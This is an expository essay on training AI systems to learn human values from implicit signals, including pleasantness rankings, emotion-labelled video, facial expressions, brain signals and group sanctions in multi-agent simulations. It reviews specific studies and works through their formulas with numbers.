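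The sigmoid function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Suppose a picnic in light rain has a utility of 1.2 and a missed bus has a utility of 0.4. The difference is 0.8, so the model gives the picnic a probability of σ(0.8) = 1/(1 + e^(−0.8)) ≈ 0.69 of being preferred. If the annotator preferred the picnic, the loss is −ln 0.69 ≈ 0.37, and training reduces it by raising the picnic's utility and lowering the bus's. If the annotator preferred missing the bus, the loss is −ln 0.31 ≈ 1.17, and training moves the two utilities the other way.

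Developers also use comparisons to learn which of two chatbot answers people prefer. Anthropic's *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021) treated the utilitarianism task the same way and found that models trained on rankings did significantly better on it than models trained by imitation.

The formula uses only differences between utilities, so adding 100 to every utility would leave its predictions unchanged. A utility of zero has no special meaning, and a utility of 0.4 could mean that missing the bus is mildly pleasant or just less unpleasant than something else. This is awkward for a utilitarian, who wants to add up the wellbeing of everyone affected. If one policy affects three people and another affects five, adding 100 to every utility adds 300 to one total and 500 to the other, which can change which policy has the higher total.

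The size of the gap between two utilities is also hard to interpret, at least when researchers keep only the pairs that nearly everyone ranks the same way. If everybody prefers A, the loss falls as the gap grows, from 0.37 at a gap of 0.8 to 0.05 at a gap of 3. Training therefore pushes the two utilities apart until other comparisons or the model's limits stop it, so an output of 0.69 from such a model is not an estimate that 69% of people would choose A.

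### Emotions and pleasantness in short videos

In *How Would The Viewer Feel?*, Mazeika, Tang and colleagues (2022) extended the approach from text to video. They collected clips from Reddit and Instagram, averaging about 14 seconds, and removed the sound so that music would not influence viewers' reactions. About 400 Amazon Mechanical Turk annotators, mostly Americans, reported their reactions for 35 cents a task.

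Their larger dataset, Video Cognitive Empathy, has 61,046 clips. About 13 annotators watched each clip, picked the emotions it made them feel from a list of 27, and rated the strength of each from 1 to 10. Since most internet videos are somewhat amusing, anyone who picked amusement also had to pick another emotion. Mazeika and colleagues kept the annotators' disagreements in the data, so a model learns to predict the distribution of reactions to a clip.

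They scored models by top-3 accuracy, which counts a model's strongest predicted emotion as correct if it is among the annotators' top three. Random guessing would score 11.1%, and always answering "amusement" would score 35.7%. The best model, VideoMAE, scored 68.9%.

Later work has improved on this a little. *StimuVAR* (2024) reports 73.5% accuracy for its own system and 73.3% for a 2023 one. Its system's accuracy falls to 48.3% when only the annotators' top emotion counts as correct, so much of the higher figure comes from the generous scoring. Nine video-language models of the time, not trained on the dataset, scored between 10.5% and 38.6%, and only one did better than always answering "amusement".

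In *Benchmarking Dynamic Affective Reasoning*, Zhang, Song and colleagues (2026) made the task harder by cutting 15,087 of the clips into segments at the points where a viewer's emotion changes. A system has to find each segment and name its emotion, and the best system did this 28.6% of the time. In one clip, someone swings out of a tree on a rope and crashes to the ground. A general-purpose model labelled the viewer's feelings after the jump as relief and then aesthetic appreciation, which it attributed to the green forest. The 28.6% figure calls for some caution because language models wrote the answer key, choosing from the emotions that human annotators had picked most often.

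Mazeika and colleagues' other dataset, Video to Valence, ranks 26,670 of the same clips by pleasantness. Nine annotators compared each pair of clips, and the dataset includes only pairs on which at least eight agreed. Annotators could mark their preference as strong or slight, but the training label records only which clip was preferred.

Ratings of how much joy a clip evoked predicted these rankings barely better than chance, with 51% accuracy against 50%. Using annotators' ratings for all 27 emotions raised the accuracy to 89.6%. A model given only the video reached 63.4%. Training it first to recognise human actions in another video collection raised this to 86.7%, which suggests that much of the skill lies in recognising what is happening.

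Models did much worse at ordering three or four clips, with a best score of 44.6% against 17% for guessing. A model that was right on 86.7% of neighbouring pairs would order at least 73% of three-clip lists correctly, even if no list contained more than one mistake. The comparisons within the lists must therefore be harder than the single pairs, perhaps because the clips are closer in pleasantness.

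Newer models are better at this, at least for still images. In *Visual Affect Analysis*, Nowicki, Marciniak and colleagues (2026) compared models' predictions with the average ratings of human viewers. On one set of AI-generated images, Gemini 3 Flash's predictions of how positive people felt correlated with their ratings at 0.97, while two halves of the human group correlated at 0.98. On an older set of photographs, the corresponding figures were 0.87 and 0.97. Gemini was much worse at predicting how stirred up people felt by the AI-generated images, with a correlation of 0.39 compared with 0.69 for the human group.

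These predictions are for an average viewer. When Nowicki and colleagues gave two other models a rater's age, sex and country, the predictions for that rater generally got slightly worse. Video also remains difficult. *Correspondence of high-dimensional emotion structures elicited by video clips* (2025) compared a Gemini model's emotion ratings with people's, one clip at a time, and found an average correlation of only 0.313, though this was well above chance.

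### Whose feelings the scores measure

All of these projects are about how people feel, but the annotators answered quite different questions.

| Dataset | What annotators judged | Whose feeling it is |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS, utilitarianism task | Which scenario is more pleasant for the person in it | The character's, as a typical American would imagine it |
| Video Cognitive Empathy | Which emotions the clip makes them feel | The annotator's own |
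| Video to Valence | Which clip other annotators would find more pleasant | Other viewers', as the annotator guesses it |

Mazeika and colleagues describe both video datasets as self-reports. That is accurate for the 27 emotions but not for the rankings, where they asked annotators which clip *other* Mechanical Turk workers would find most pleasant, and to use their own opinion only if they were unsure. If all nine annotators like spiders but assume that other people don't, they should all rank a spider clip as the unpleasant one, and the dataset will record near-perfect agreement on a preference that none of them has. By contrast, raters in *Human and Machine Annotations Predict Brain Responses to Naturalistic Movies Across Development* (2026) were told to rate valence by their own immediate feeling, not by the feelings of the characters.

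Mazeika and colleagues also suggested that annotators imagine standing beside the person filming, which can change the feelings they report. A skateboarder's fall may be funny when watched on a phone but alarming from two metres away, and the final label does not show which viewpoint the annotator had in mind.

The clips also lack context. In 14 silent seconds of one man wrestling another to the ground, a viewer may be unable to tell an assault from an arrest, or bullying from a game between friends. Annotators could mark a clip as impossible to understand without its sound, but they could not find out what had happened before it began. This is a serious problem for judging what the two men did, but less of one for predicting how viewers feel, since the viewers did not know either. Mazeika and colleagues do not offer the data for judging actions, and they discourage anyone from using it in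 deployed systems, mainly because the annotators do not represent other cultures or any particular individual.

### From pleasantness to moral value

The best argument for treating valence as a measure of value comes from hedonism, the view that pleasure is the only thing good in itself and pain the only thing bad in itself. The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick defended it, and Peter Singer, who used to think that satisfying people's preferences is what matters, now favours something close to it. If hedonism is true, and the right act is the one that leaves everyone affected with the best balance of pleasure over pain, a perfect predictor of pleasantness would supply all the values a moral machine needs. The machine would only have to forecast the effects of each act and add up the pleasure and pain.

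Mazeika and colleagues make a more modest claim. They call pleasure the least contentious intrinsic good, and conclude that predicting it is an important part of modelling human values. Most of their argument is against the usual alternatives, measuring what people choose or what they want. People can spend all day on social media and feel worse for it. Derek Parfit imagined a cheap pill that is highly addictive and gives no pleasure. If the aim were to satisfy as many preferences as possible, getting people addicted would be good, because it would give them more preferences to satisfy. Singer borrows John Rawls's example of a person who most wants to count blades of grass, though it brings no happiness, and doubts that satisfying this wish is important.

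These are good reasons not to equate wellbeing with choices or preferences, but they do not show that wellbeing consists only of pleasure. Even if pleasure is the least contentious good, it need not be the only one. The reasons also concern how well someone's life goes, which is very different from how much a stranger enjoys a short clip.

The lying doctor from the hospital example scores well if we measure the patient's feelings at the time. A hedonist can fairly reply that this measure covers too little of the patient's life, since an untreated cancer will cause far more suffering than the truth would have. But that reply defends judging acts by the total happiness and suffering of everyone affected, over their whole lives, and none of these datasets contains that total.

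Deserved punishment is a harder case because prison is at least as unpleasant for an innocent person as for a burglar, so the prisoners' feelings do not show which sentence was just. Viewers' feelings do not show this either. Some of Mazeika and colleagues' clips came from a Reddit forum called JusticeServed, whose audience presumably enjoys seeing wrongdoers get caught, and would enjoy an innocent person's arrest just as much if the clip hid the person's innocence. Utilitarians usually answer that punishing the guilty deters crime, while punishing the innocent makes everyone less safe. Their opponents think that framing an innocent person would be wrong even if nobody found out. On either view, the judgement depends on facts about guilt or consequences that a pleasantness score leaves out. ETHICS itself covers what people deserve in a separate task about justice.

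Viewers can also enjoy watching someone get hurt. Another source forum is called HadToHurt. For one clip that Mazeika and colleagues print as an example, 79% of responses included amusement and 7% included empathic pain, meaning pain felt through understanding someone else's. If clips are ranked by viewers' pleasure, an injured person's suffering lowers a clip's rank only to the extent that it reduces that pleasure.

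The ETHICS task has the opposite gap, because it scores how pleasant a scenario is for the person in it and leaves out everyone else. "I found a wallet and kept the cash" could easily rank above "I found a wallet and spent the afternoon returning it", since the owner's experience isn't counted. This is a serious omission for a task named after utilitarianism, because utilitarians count everybody's wellbeing equally.

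The obvious fix is to score the feelings of everyone affected and add up the scores. This requires a zero point, which pairwise comparisons cannot provide. It also raises an old objection to hedonism: if enough people are slightly amused by a clip of someone breaking a wrist, their combined pleasure outweighs the injury. Some hedonists accept this conclusion, while many people reject hedonism because of it.

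The 27 emotions may be more useful than the pleasantness rankings for learning moral evaluations. Mazeika and colleagues defined anger for their annotators as a response to something "bad and unfair", and admiration as involving approval of someone. Both definitions include a judgement about what happened, whether or not it is correct. Their definition of sadness does not, so these labels could separate the nurse's anger at the lie from the nurse's sadness over the illness.

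## Reading reactions from faces, bodies and brains

Emotion labels are slow to collect because someone has to stop and say what they feel. A camera could record the nurse's expression all day without interrupting. Hibbard's 2001 proposal depended on this kind of implicit feedback. Researchers have since built several systems that learn from faces and brain signals, but most learn tasks, such as driving a toy taxi, rather than morals. A system that learned moral evaluations from people's faces would have the same technical problems and some additional ones.

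### From a watcher's face to a reward

*The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) divides the problem into two steps. In the first, researchers film people watching a program whose rewards the researchers know, and train a model to predict the rewards from the people's faces. In the second, people watch a program that has no access to its rewards. The model estimates the rewards from their faces, and the program uses these estimates to change its behaviour. The model's only input is the face, with no information about what the program is doing, so in principle it can work for other tasks too.

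The first step requires watchers who care what happens. Seventeen people, mostly computer science students, watched a game called Robotaxi, in which a small bus moves around a grid of 64 squares. Picking up a passenger earned $6, hitting a roadblock cost $1 and hitting a parked car cost $5. Each watcher got $12 in poker chips, paid $4 to lease each taxi and kept whatever was left at the end. The researchers deliberately made the bus drive badly, sometimes sending it straight toward the parked cars. They said they were recording reactions for research, but did not ask anyone to teach the bus or make facial expressions at it.

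Cui and colleagues first checked whether the faces contained any usable information. The six of them watched the recordings next to a version of the game that hid what each object was, and tried to rank the three kinds of object from best to worst. They scored the rankings with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for the correct order, −1 for the reverse and 0 on average for guessing. They averaged only 0.21, and just one, who scored 0.57, did significantly better than chance.

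The trained model used software that measures facial movements and head position in each video frame. From a few seconds of these measurements, a neural network gave a probability for each of the three rewards. A single reaction is weak evidence, so the system combined many. There are six ways to match three objects with three rewards, and each match m starts with a probability of 1/6. After each reaction the system updates them:

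new P(m) ∝ old P(m) × p(the reward that m gives this object | face).

Suppose the bus hits an unknown object and, from the watcher's face, the network estimates probabilities of 0.5 for +6, 0.3 for −1 and 0.2 for −5. Two of the six matches give this object +6, and their combined probability rises from 0.33 to 0.50. A second identical reaction raises it to 0.66.

On recordings held back from training, the system's rankings were significantly better than guessing. Ten new people then watched the bus live while the system updated its estimate of the rewards and drove accordingly. It did better than random driving in nine sessions, and in seven its final estimate favoured rewards that lead to the best possible driving. The test was informal because the pandemic prevented a laboratory study, so the researchers recruited unpaid friends and ran it at home.

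They also tested the Robotaxi model on another task. Fourteen of the original watchers saw a robot arm sort objects into a recycling bin, earning $2 for a can and losing $1 for anything else. The model rated how positive the watchers' faces were during eight arm movements. Its ratings, averaged over the watchers, put the movements in nearly the right order (τ = 0.70, p = 0.034). That is impressive for a model trained on reactions to a cartoon bus, but it had already trained on these people's faces and ranked only eight movements.

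The payments gave the researchers a correct label for each facial reaction, but they also tied the reactions to the watchers' own gains and losses, the "particular interest" that Hume excluded from moral feeling. If the bus had earned its $6 by robbing a passenger, the correct label would still have been +6. To train a moral version of this method, researchers would need footage of acts whose moral value they already knew, and those labels would have to come from another source, most likely people's moral verdicts.

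### Teaching a drone with facial expressions

Pollak, Salfinger and Hummel (2022), in *Teaching Drones on the Fly*, asked people to show their feelings on purpose, much as a dog owner does in training. Their sixteen volunteers used a web page that played recorded flights in place of a real drone. A volunteer clicked one of three commands, watched the drone fly to a hammer, a book or a bottle, and reacted to a webcam for five seconds. An existing classifier gave probabilities for seven expressions, and fixed weights turned them into a reward:

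r = 3·P(happy) + 1·P(surprise) + 0·P(neutral) − 2·P(disgust) − 2·P(fear) − 3·P(angry) − 3·P(sad).

A face classified as 60% happy, 30% neutral and 10% angry gives a reward of 1.8 − 0.3 = 1.5. For each command, the program tracked each flight's average reward and chose the flight with the highest average.

The program learned all three commands in 57% of 21 sessions, against about 4% for guessing, and learned none in fewer than 10%. The scores for approving and disapproving faces were far apart for some volunteers but hard to tell apart for one. Across the group, many faces meant as disapproval got a positive score. When Pollak and colleagues fitted a separate model to predict approval or disapproval from all seven probabilities, it was still wrong 20% of the time. These volunteers were trying to be understood, whereas a nurse at a patient's bedside would probably try to hide any anger.

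### Rewards from brain waves

Brain signals are harder to hide. Electroencephalography (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp, and it picks up a characteristic response, called an error-related potential, when someone notices a mistake. Kim, Shin and Jang (2025), in *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals*, used this response to train a simulated robot arm to carry an object past obstacles. A decoder estimates the probability p that a watcher has just perceived an error, and the arm's reward at each step is

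r = r_task + α(0.5 − p).

Here r_task rewards success and penalises collisions, and α sets the weight of the brain signal. With p = 0.8 and α = 0.3, the brain signal lowers the reward by 0.09.

Without the brain signal, the arm succeeded in 22% of attempts. With the signal weighted at α = 0.3 it succeeded in 37%, but at α = 0.5 it succeeded in only 14%. Kim and colleagues think the heavier weight amplified the noise in the signal and made the arm too cautious. Results varied widely from run to run, so the best weight is uncertain. In a similar experiment in a master's thesis, *Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control* (Kim, 2025), the highest of the three weights tested, 0.7, worked best.

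Both experiments replayed recordings from a public dataset of twelve people who had watched another robot, so nobody was watching either arm. The experiments show that a program can learn from noisy error signals, but not that people watching live would produce useful ones. The signal is also limited as a guide to morality. It appears when a robot does something the watcher did not expect, and an unexpected action, such as a pianist's wrong note, need not be immoral.

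*EEG-Based Brain-LLM Interface for Human Preference Aligned Generation* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) records people's brain responses to a system's own output, with the aim of helping people who cannot speak or type. Ten healthy volunteers wore an EEG cap while they looked at AI-generated images and rated each one satisfactory or not. A model predicted the ratings from the brain signals with 81% accuracy, after the researchers had dropped every image that a volunteer rated inconsistently. When the model detected dissatisfaction, a language model rewrote the prompt and the image generator tried again. For one generator, GPT-4o Image, the share of satisfactory images rose from 65% to 92%. But the main comparison is with the first image alone, so some of the gain may come from having more attempts. The feedback also did not change the generator, so it would not improve results for the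 next user.

Donoso (2026), in *A New Strategy for Artificial Intelligence*, goes further and proposes using brain activity to align AI models with human values. The method would add a term to the reward used to train chatbots, based on activity in brain regions that respond to how much people value something. The paper is purely theoretical, and Donoso works for a neurotechnology company. One finding the paper cites counts against using the method to teach moral evaluations. A region near the front of the brain seems to register the value of different kinds of goods in a "common currency". If so, its activity would not distinguish moral approval of an act from wanting food.

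### Brain scans of people making moral judgements

Few projects have applied non-verbal reactions to moral questions. In *Alfie*, Turan, Schramowski and colleagues (2020) built a talking robot head that answers questions beginning "Is it okay to" and sometimes asks whether the user agrees. They also hoped to detect disagreement from users' faces and gaze, but the version they described collected only spoken answers.

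*Inducing Human-like Biases in Moral Reasoning Language Models* (Karpov, Cho and colleagues, 2024) is the study closest to this section's question. It used existing functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) scans, which track blood flow in the brain. The people in the scanner read short stories about harmful or impure acts, some intentional and some accidental, and about neutral acts. They then rated how moral or immoral each act was on a four-point scale.

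Karpov and colleagues gave the same stories to four language models, the largest with 864 million parameters. They trained some models to predict the brain activity that went with each story, summarised as 1,024 numbers. They trained others on the right-or-wrong labels in ETHICS, and others on both. They hoped that training a model to process moral stories more like the brain does would also help it judge new cases.

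The "brain score" measures the similarity between the language model and the brain. A simple statistical model predicts brain activity from the language model's internal activity, and the score is the correlation between predicted and actual brain activity on stories held back from training. A score of 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

| Model | Before training | After training on ETHICS and brain scans |
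|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | 0.217 | 0.213 |
| RoBERTa-large | 0.173 | 0.156 |
| DeBERTa-v2-xlarge | 0.271 | 0.273 |

None of the training methods significantly improved the scores. Adding brain scans did not consistently improve accuracy on ETHICS compared with training on ETHICS alone. As a check, the researchers also looked at brain regions involved in vision, where they expected no benefit. The models scored no better in the regions linked to moral reasoning than in the vision regions.

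This is weak evidence that brain data can never help. The models were small and already dated in 2024, and Karpov and colleagues think the field needs much more data on moral reasoning. But a higher brain score would not have proved much either, because a scan of someone reading about an accidental poisoning also records the brain activity involved in reading the sentences and picturing the scene. It also records the activity behind a judgement equally well whether that judgement is sound or mistaken.

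### What a facial movement shows about an emotion

The drone's formula assumes that a face classified as angry belongs to someone who is angry. Psychologists have argued about that assumption for decades. The most cited challenge is *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (2019), a review by Lisa Feldman Barrett and four other scientists of research on six emotions, including anger, sadness and happiness. The review found that people scowl when angry and smile when happy more often than chance, but not reliably. On average, adults in the studies scowled about 30% of the time when they were angry. People also scowl when concentrating or confused, and the expressions that go with an emotion vary across cultures, situations and individuals.

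A made-up example shows why both kinds of error matter. Suppose a nurse is angry during 100 of 1,000 recorded moments and scowls in 30 of those 100. If the nurse also scowls in 10% of the other 900 moments, that adds 90 scowls, for a total of 120. A system that treats every scowl as anger would be right about only 30 of the 120, or one in four, and would miss 70 angry moments.

Other researchers find more regularity. Alan Cowen, Dacher Keltner and colleagues argue that studies of six emotions and a few textbook expressions are too narrow to settle the question. In *Sixteen facial expressions occur in similar contexts worldwide* (2021), they used a neural network to analyse six million videos from 144 countries. Certain expressions tended to occur in certain situations, such as weddings or fireworks, and about 70% of this pattern was shared across twelve world regions. However, the network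 had learned from human raters how to label expressions, and the researchers did not measure what the people in the videos felt.

*Do Emotions Result in Their Predicted Facial Expressions?*, a 2021 meta-analysis by Juan Durán and José-Miguel Fernández-Dols, combined studies that had measured both people's emotions and their facial expressions. The full predicted expression accompanied the emotion only about 13% of the time, or 23% if partial expressions counted. The strength of the emotion correlated with the strength of the expression at about 0.30.

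These findings are compatible, because smiles can be more common at weddings than at funerals everywhere in the world even if people don't smile in most happy moments. A system that averages thousands of faces might therefore learn which kinds of event people tend to enjoy, but still be unable to tell whether a particular nurse is angry. European law already restricts emotion recognition in workplaces and schools.

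The robot studies support the sceptics' view of smiles. In Robotaxi, smiling was common but was not associated with either good or bad events, although several earlier systems had treated every smile as approval. For *Signal or 'Noise'*, Stiber, Khan and colleagues (2026) put a coffee-making robot in a university hallway for three weeks and filmed 49 people using it. People smiled at 60% of the robot's errors, but they also smiled when nothing had gone wrong in 62% of all interactions. Grimaces were more informative because they appeared only after errors, but they followed just 21% of errors.

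A system can avoid the dispute by not naming emotions. EMPATHIC learns directly which movements predict a reward, and *Breaking the 15% Barrier* (2026), a study of a robot that approaches people, treats a smile as observable behaviour rather than a reading of someone's inner state. This is sensible for a robot that only has to predict whether a customer will stay. It is less useful for moral learning, where the system needs to learn whether the nurse is angry or sad.

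### Which event a frown is about

Even a correctly identified emotion is useless for training if the system attaches it to the wrong event. In Robotaxi, people's frowns and nods most often began about a second and a half after the event that prompted them. But reactions of all kinds were common from 2.8 seconds before an event, when people saw it coming, to 3.6 seconds after it. Cui and colleagues also tried and failed to predict how good each move was. They suspect timing was the cause, because the footage for two consecutive moves is almost identical, even when one move is good and the other bad.

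Those watchers sat alone in a quiet room with nothing else to look at. In the hallway with the coffee robot, people reacted to all but one of the 43 errors, but their reactions took 19 seconds on average, and this time varied very widely. They also reacted to their friends, to passers-by and to their phones. Some mistook correct behaviour for an error, such as when the robot picked up two cups to protect their hands from the heat. People whose earlier coffee had gone wrong also reacted when the robot got it right, so a well-timed reaction could mean either failure or success.

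Stiber and colleagues suggest using more context, such as where people are looking and whether several of them react together. Speech helped most clearly. People in groups said something informative about 96% of the errors, for example that the robot had dropped the capsule, compared with only 15% for people on their own. But relying on speech means depending on words again, which gives up much of the advantage of reading faces.

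Moral reactions can also come much later than 19 seconds. A nurse might open the scan an hour after the doctor lied about it, and scowl at the screen while the doctor is down the corridor comforting another patient. A system that matched facial expressions to events by time alone would record the scowl as a reaction to the doctor comforting the patient.

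## Learning norms from public approval and punishment

With enough examples of public sanctions, a system could learn a group's norms, the patterns of behaviour that the group upholds by rewarding or punishing its members. For example, a driver who cuts in and gets honked at usually knows why, because the honk comes within seconds, and everyone nearby can hear it. Some honks only warn of danger, but interpreting sanctions still requires less guesswork than reading faces. Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021), in *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, built simulated agents that learn this way, and they use honking as one of their examples.

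### How the agents learn what to punish

The agents move around a grid and can fire a beam that "zaps" any agent a few squares ahead. An agent has an opportunity to sanction whenever another agent is in range. The simulation records disapproval if it fires and approval if it does not. Each record includes what the agent with the opportunity saw just before it chose. Every agent receives all the records, including those of encounters it did not witness.

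Each agent uses these records to train its own classifier, a neural network that looks at a scene c and outputs a number Ψ(c) between 0 and 1. Training minimizes the same cross-entropy loss as in models of moral verdicts, with zaps in place of annotators' answers, so Ψ(c) is higher for scenes that tend to draw zaps. But zaps are rare, so each training step samples 32 zaps and 1,024 non-zaps and averages the two groups separately, which changes what the output means. If f₁(c) is how common a scene is among zaps and f₀(c) is how common it is among non-zaps, the best possible output is

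Ψ(c) = f₁(c) / (f₁(c) + f₀(c)).

Suppose 20% of encounters involve a grey agent, and agents zap grey agents 6% of the time and all others 1% of the time. Encounters with grey agents then make up 60% of the zaps but only 19% of the non-zaps, so the classifier's output for a grey agent is 0.60/(0.60 + 0.19) ≈ 0.76. The classifier labels grey agents as disapproved of, even though 94% of encounters with them end without a zap.

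An extra reward then gives each agent a motive to punish in line with its classifier:

The value is +α if the agent zaps another agent and Ψ(c) ≥ 0.5, −β if it zaps another agent and Ψ(c) < 0.5, and 0 if it does not zap.

Vinitsky and colleagues set α to 0.2 and β to 0.4 in one of their two games. An agent gets no extra reward for obeying a norm. It learns to obey because a first zap freezes it for 25 steps, and a second soon afterwards takes away 10 points and removes it from the game for a while.

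The agents' behaviour and their classifiers reinforce each other. If agents happen to zap grey agents slightly more often than others, their classifiers learn the difference, and the extra reward makes them zap grey agents even more. Vinitsky and colleagues call this a bandwagon effect. They stop training the classifiers after a fixed number of steps, partly because once a norm works and nobody misbehaves, there are no new examples of misbehaviour to train on, and the classifiers may lose the ability to recognise it.

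### The effect on cooperation

In the first game, Allelopathic Harvest, sixteen agents plant and eat red, green and blue berries. Each colour grows faster the more of it there is, so the agents would collect more if they all planted the same one. But half of them earn double for red berries and the other half for green. Planting also takes time away from eating, so each agent has an incentive to leave it to others. Agents take on the colour of the berry they last planted and tend to turn grey after eating, which makes freeloaders easy to spot.

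In the second game, Clean Up with Startup Problem, apples grow only if the agents clear more of one kind of pollution than of the other. Again they have to agree on a job and then get enough agents to do it.

Comparison groups used the same learning algorithm, A3C, and the same beam, but had no extra reward for following a classifier. The groups with classifiers did better in both games. Over 20 runs of the berry game, their leading colour came to cover more than half of the berry sites on average, and the agents earned more in total, even counting the reward lost to punishments. Over 10 runs of the cleaning game, they concentrated more on one kind of pollution and again earned more. These gains came with a change in whom the agents zapped rather than with less fighting, as the number of zaps stayed about the same in the berry game and rose in the cleaning game.

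Results varied widely between runs, and some groups settled on blue berries, which no agent prefers to red or green. If the agents happen to plant a lot of blue berries early and zap those who don't plant, their classifiers learn to approve of planting blue.

Vinitsky and colleagues also tested parts of the design in the cleaning game. Agents that learned only from sanctions they saw themselves did better than the comparison group but worse than agents that had access to every sanction. When the classifiers never stopped training, the group's earnings rose quickly and then fell back.

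The colours make the task much easier than it would be in a hospital. The classifier takes a single image as input, so it can learn to label grey agents as disapproved of, but it can't detect an act that leaves no visible trace, such as a doctor lying about a scan. Vinitsky and colleagues suggest using short video clips instead, which would help with some norms of this kind.

### Approval as reinforcement in human groups

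The philosopher Cadenas (2023), in *The Role of Social Reinforcement in Norm Transmission and Cultural Evolution*, argues that approval and disapproval passed on norms among early humans in a similar way. Theorists of cultural evolution have usually treated reinforcement, meaning a consequence that makes a behaviour more likely to recur, as a dangerous or unreliable way for individuals to learn alone. Someone who learns about poisonous mushrooms by eating them may die, and a farmer whose crop fails may never find out whether the seed, the soil or the weather was to blame. A scolding is less harmful and comes while the learner is still making the mistake. People also had good reason to care about approval, because in bands that carried few possessions, a good reputation might be a person's most valuable asset.

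Cadenas proposes that people could learn to value approval, whereas many theorists assume they are born valuing it. In this account, a parent's good mood tends to come with food and warmth, and a bad mood with harsh sounds, so a child comes to treat the parent's feelings as good or bad in themselves. The proposal explains how norms could have spread, but does not establish that they did spread this way.

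The account also depends on the learner and teacher having similar interests. A farmer has no reason to teach their own child bad farming, but a rival might have one. Cadenas thinks early group hunting met this condition well enough, because everyone could see who took too much meat and had a reason to object.

Some disapproval may have little to do with harm. *Rethinking Norm Psychology* argues that much enforcement has a simple explanation. People find familiar behaviour pleasant to watch and unfamiliar behaviour unpleasant, and they are less friendly when they feel bad. If so, a record of sanctions will partly reflect what the group finds unfamiliar.

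### Why pointless rules can help

Groups enforce many rules that make no direct difference to anyone's welfare, such as what colour to wear to a funeral. Researchers call these "silly rules". Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2020) studied how such rules affect a group in *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement*. They simulated agents that eat 24 kinds of berry, each worth four points. One kind is poisonous, and 100 steps after an agent eats it, every berry becomes worth only one point to that agent. By then the agent has usually eaten many other berries, so it has difficulty learning which kind caused the loss.

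One version of the game had no taboos, a second had a taboo on the poisonous berry, and a third added a taboo on one harmless berry. When an agent breaks a taboo, the others see it change colour. Any agent that is zapped loses 35 points. The zapper gains 15 points if the target broke a taboo and loses 20 if the target was innocent. The game sets the taboos, so the agents only have to learn to enforce and obey them.

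Agents avoided the poisonous berry better when eating it was taboo, because punishment comes much sooner than the poison's effects. The published version of the study, *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (2022), found that the taboo on the harmless berry raised overall earnings further, because it gave agents more offenders to practise punishing. An agent has to recognise an offender, get close and aim, whichever taboo was broken. Once agents punish reliably, they also have a reason to avoid the poisonous berry.

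The benefit appears in the middle stages of learning, but agents miss out on a harmless food, and the group loses 20 points overall with every successful punishment. Köster and colleagues also describe a different advantage from a 2019 simulation. Groups with silly rules that imposed little burden kept more of their members when confidence in the group's important rules fell, because the extra rules gave members more chances to see whether anyone was still enforcing the rules.

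None of this makes the harmless berry wrong to eat, but an agent that knows only who gets zapped cannot tell the two taboos apart, because both bring the same change of colour and the same punishment. People can also be unable to tell useful rules from arbitrary ones. Some Latin American groups add ash when they cook maize, and generally give no reason except tradition. The ash helps the body absorb niacin, which prevents pellagra, a potentially fatal disease. A newcomer who ignored every rule that nobody could justify would leave out the ash.

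### Hadfield's case against fixed values

Gillian Hadfield, an economist and legal scholar who co-wrote the silly-rules study, thinks AI developers should build systems that can learn whatever norms a community currently enforces. In the talk *Alignment is social*, Hadfield (2025) criticised two common methods. Developers either ask people which of two answers they prefer and train a model on the choices, or write down principles for the model to follow. Hadfield objects that both methods treat values as fixed content to put into a machine, when norms depend on what a group's members currently do and punish. Norms about wearing masks, for example, changed quickly during the COVID-19 pandemic. Written principles don't solve this, because courts or something similar must settle what a phrase like "due process" requires. Hadfield also considers it undemocratic for researchers to decide which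 values are good.

On this view, systems instead need "normative competence", the ability to notice sanctions, work out which behaviour caused them and adjust. A person joining any human community could work out what was acceptable there without knowing its rules in advance. Hadfield illustrates the advantage with a robot that earns a reward for each box it carries across a room. If someone puts a vase in its path, the robot knocks it over, because the vase has no effect on its reward. A worker paid by the box would walk around the vase, knowing that the employer might deduct the damage from their pay and that other people would think less of them. In *Building AI for the Democratic Matrix*, Hadfield, Trivedi and Hadfield-Menell (2026) extend the argument to politics, holding that democracies will need AI agents whose choices mirror those of their human members.

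Current language models have only part of this ability. *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) puts models in simulated cafés and shops where everyone else knows a hidden, arbitrary rule, such as which door to leave by. Anyone who breaks the rule gets a red X that everyone can see. A model has 200 steps to work out the rule and must then complete new tasks without breaking it. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 55.3% of attempts and GPT-5.6 Sol in 44.0%. When the researchers told GPT-5.6 Sol the rule, it succeeded in 90.7%, so most of its difficulty was in learning the rule. The human figure was 88%, but this figure counts only the best performance on each rule.

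The models learned mostly from their own punishments and little from watching others behave acceptably. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol continued to assume that agents must keep their distance from members of other groups, while others broke this supposed rule 173 times without punishment. Vinitsky and colleagues' classifier is designed to use this kind of evidence, because it counts the absence of a zap as approval.

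Models also copy habits that nobody enforces. Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Room*, had a newcomer join a group of language models that were debating exam questions. The others shared their reasoning only if the newcomer followed a hidden rule, such as writing "brimble" instead of "because". Individual members also had quirks, such as writing in lowercase, that didn't affect who could see the reasoning. The better the newcomer followed the rule, the more it copied the quirks. The researchers then limited its answers to 200 words and gave the others long-winded quirks, such as opening with a sonnet. Children copy less when copying has drawbacks, but the newcomer kept copying, and its accuracy and rule-following dropped sharply. The newcomer was a small model, although larger models edited its messages.

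### When the group punishes the wrong person

Better models may well overcome these failures, but even a system that tracked sanctions perfectly would provide no grounds for criticising the people who impose them, because its only standard would be what they punish. Suppose a nurse reports the doctor who lied about the scan, and the other staff stop speaking to the nurse. A system that learns from their behaviour will learn to classify reporting a colleague as forbidden, with more confidence as it sees more such cases.

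The fact that people follow a norm does not show that they agree with it. *The seven troubles with norm-compliant robots* points out that people often follow norms they do not endorse, or accept norms without realising that the norms go against their own needs. Vinitsky and colleagues acknowledge that some games might lead their agents only to harmful or deeply unfair norms.

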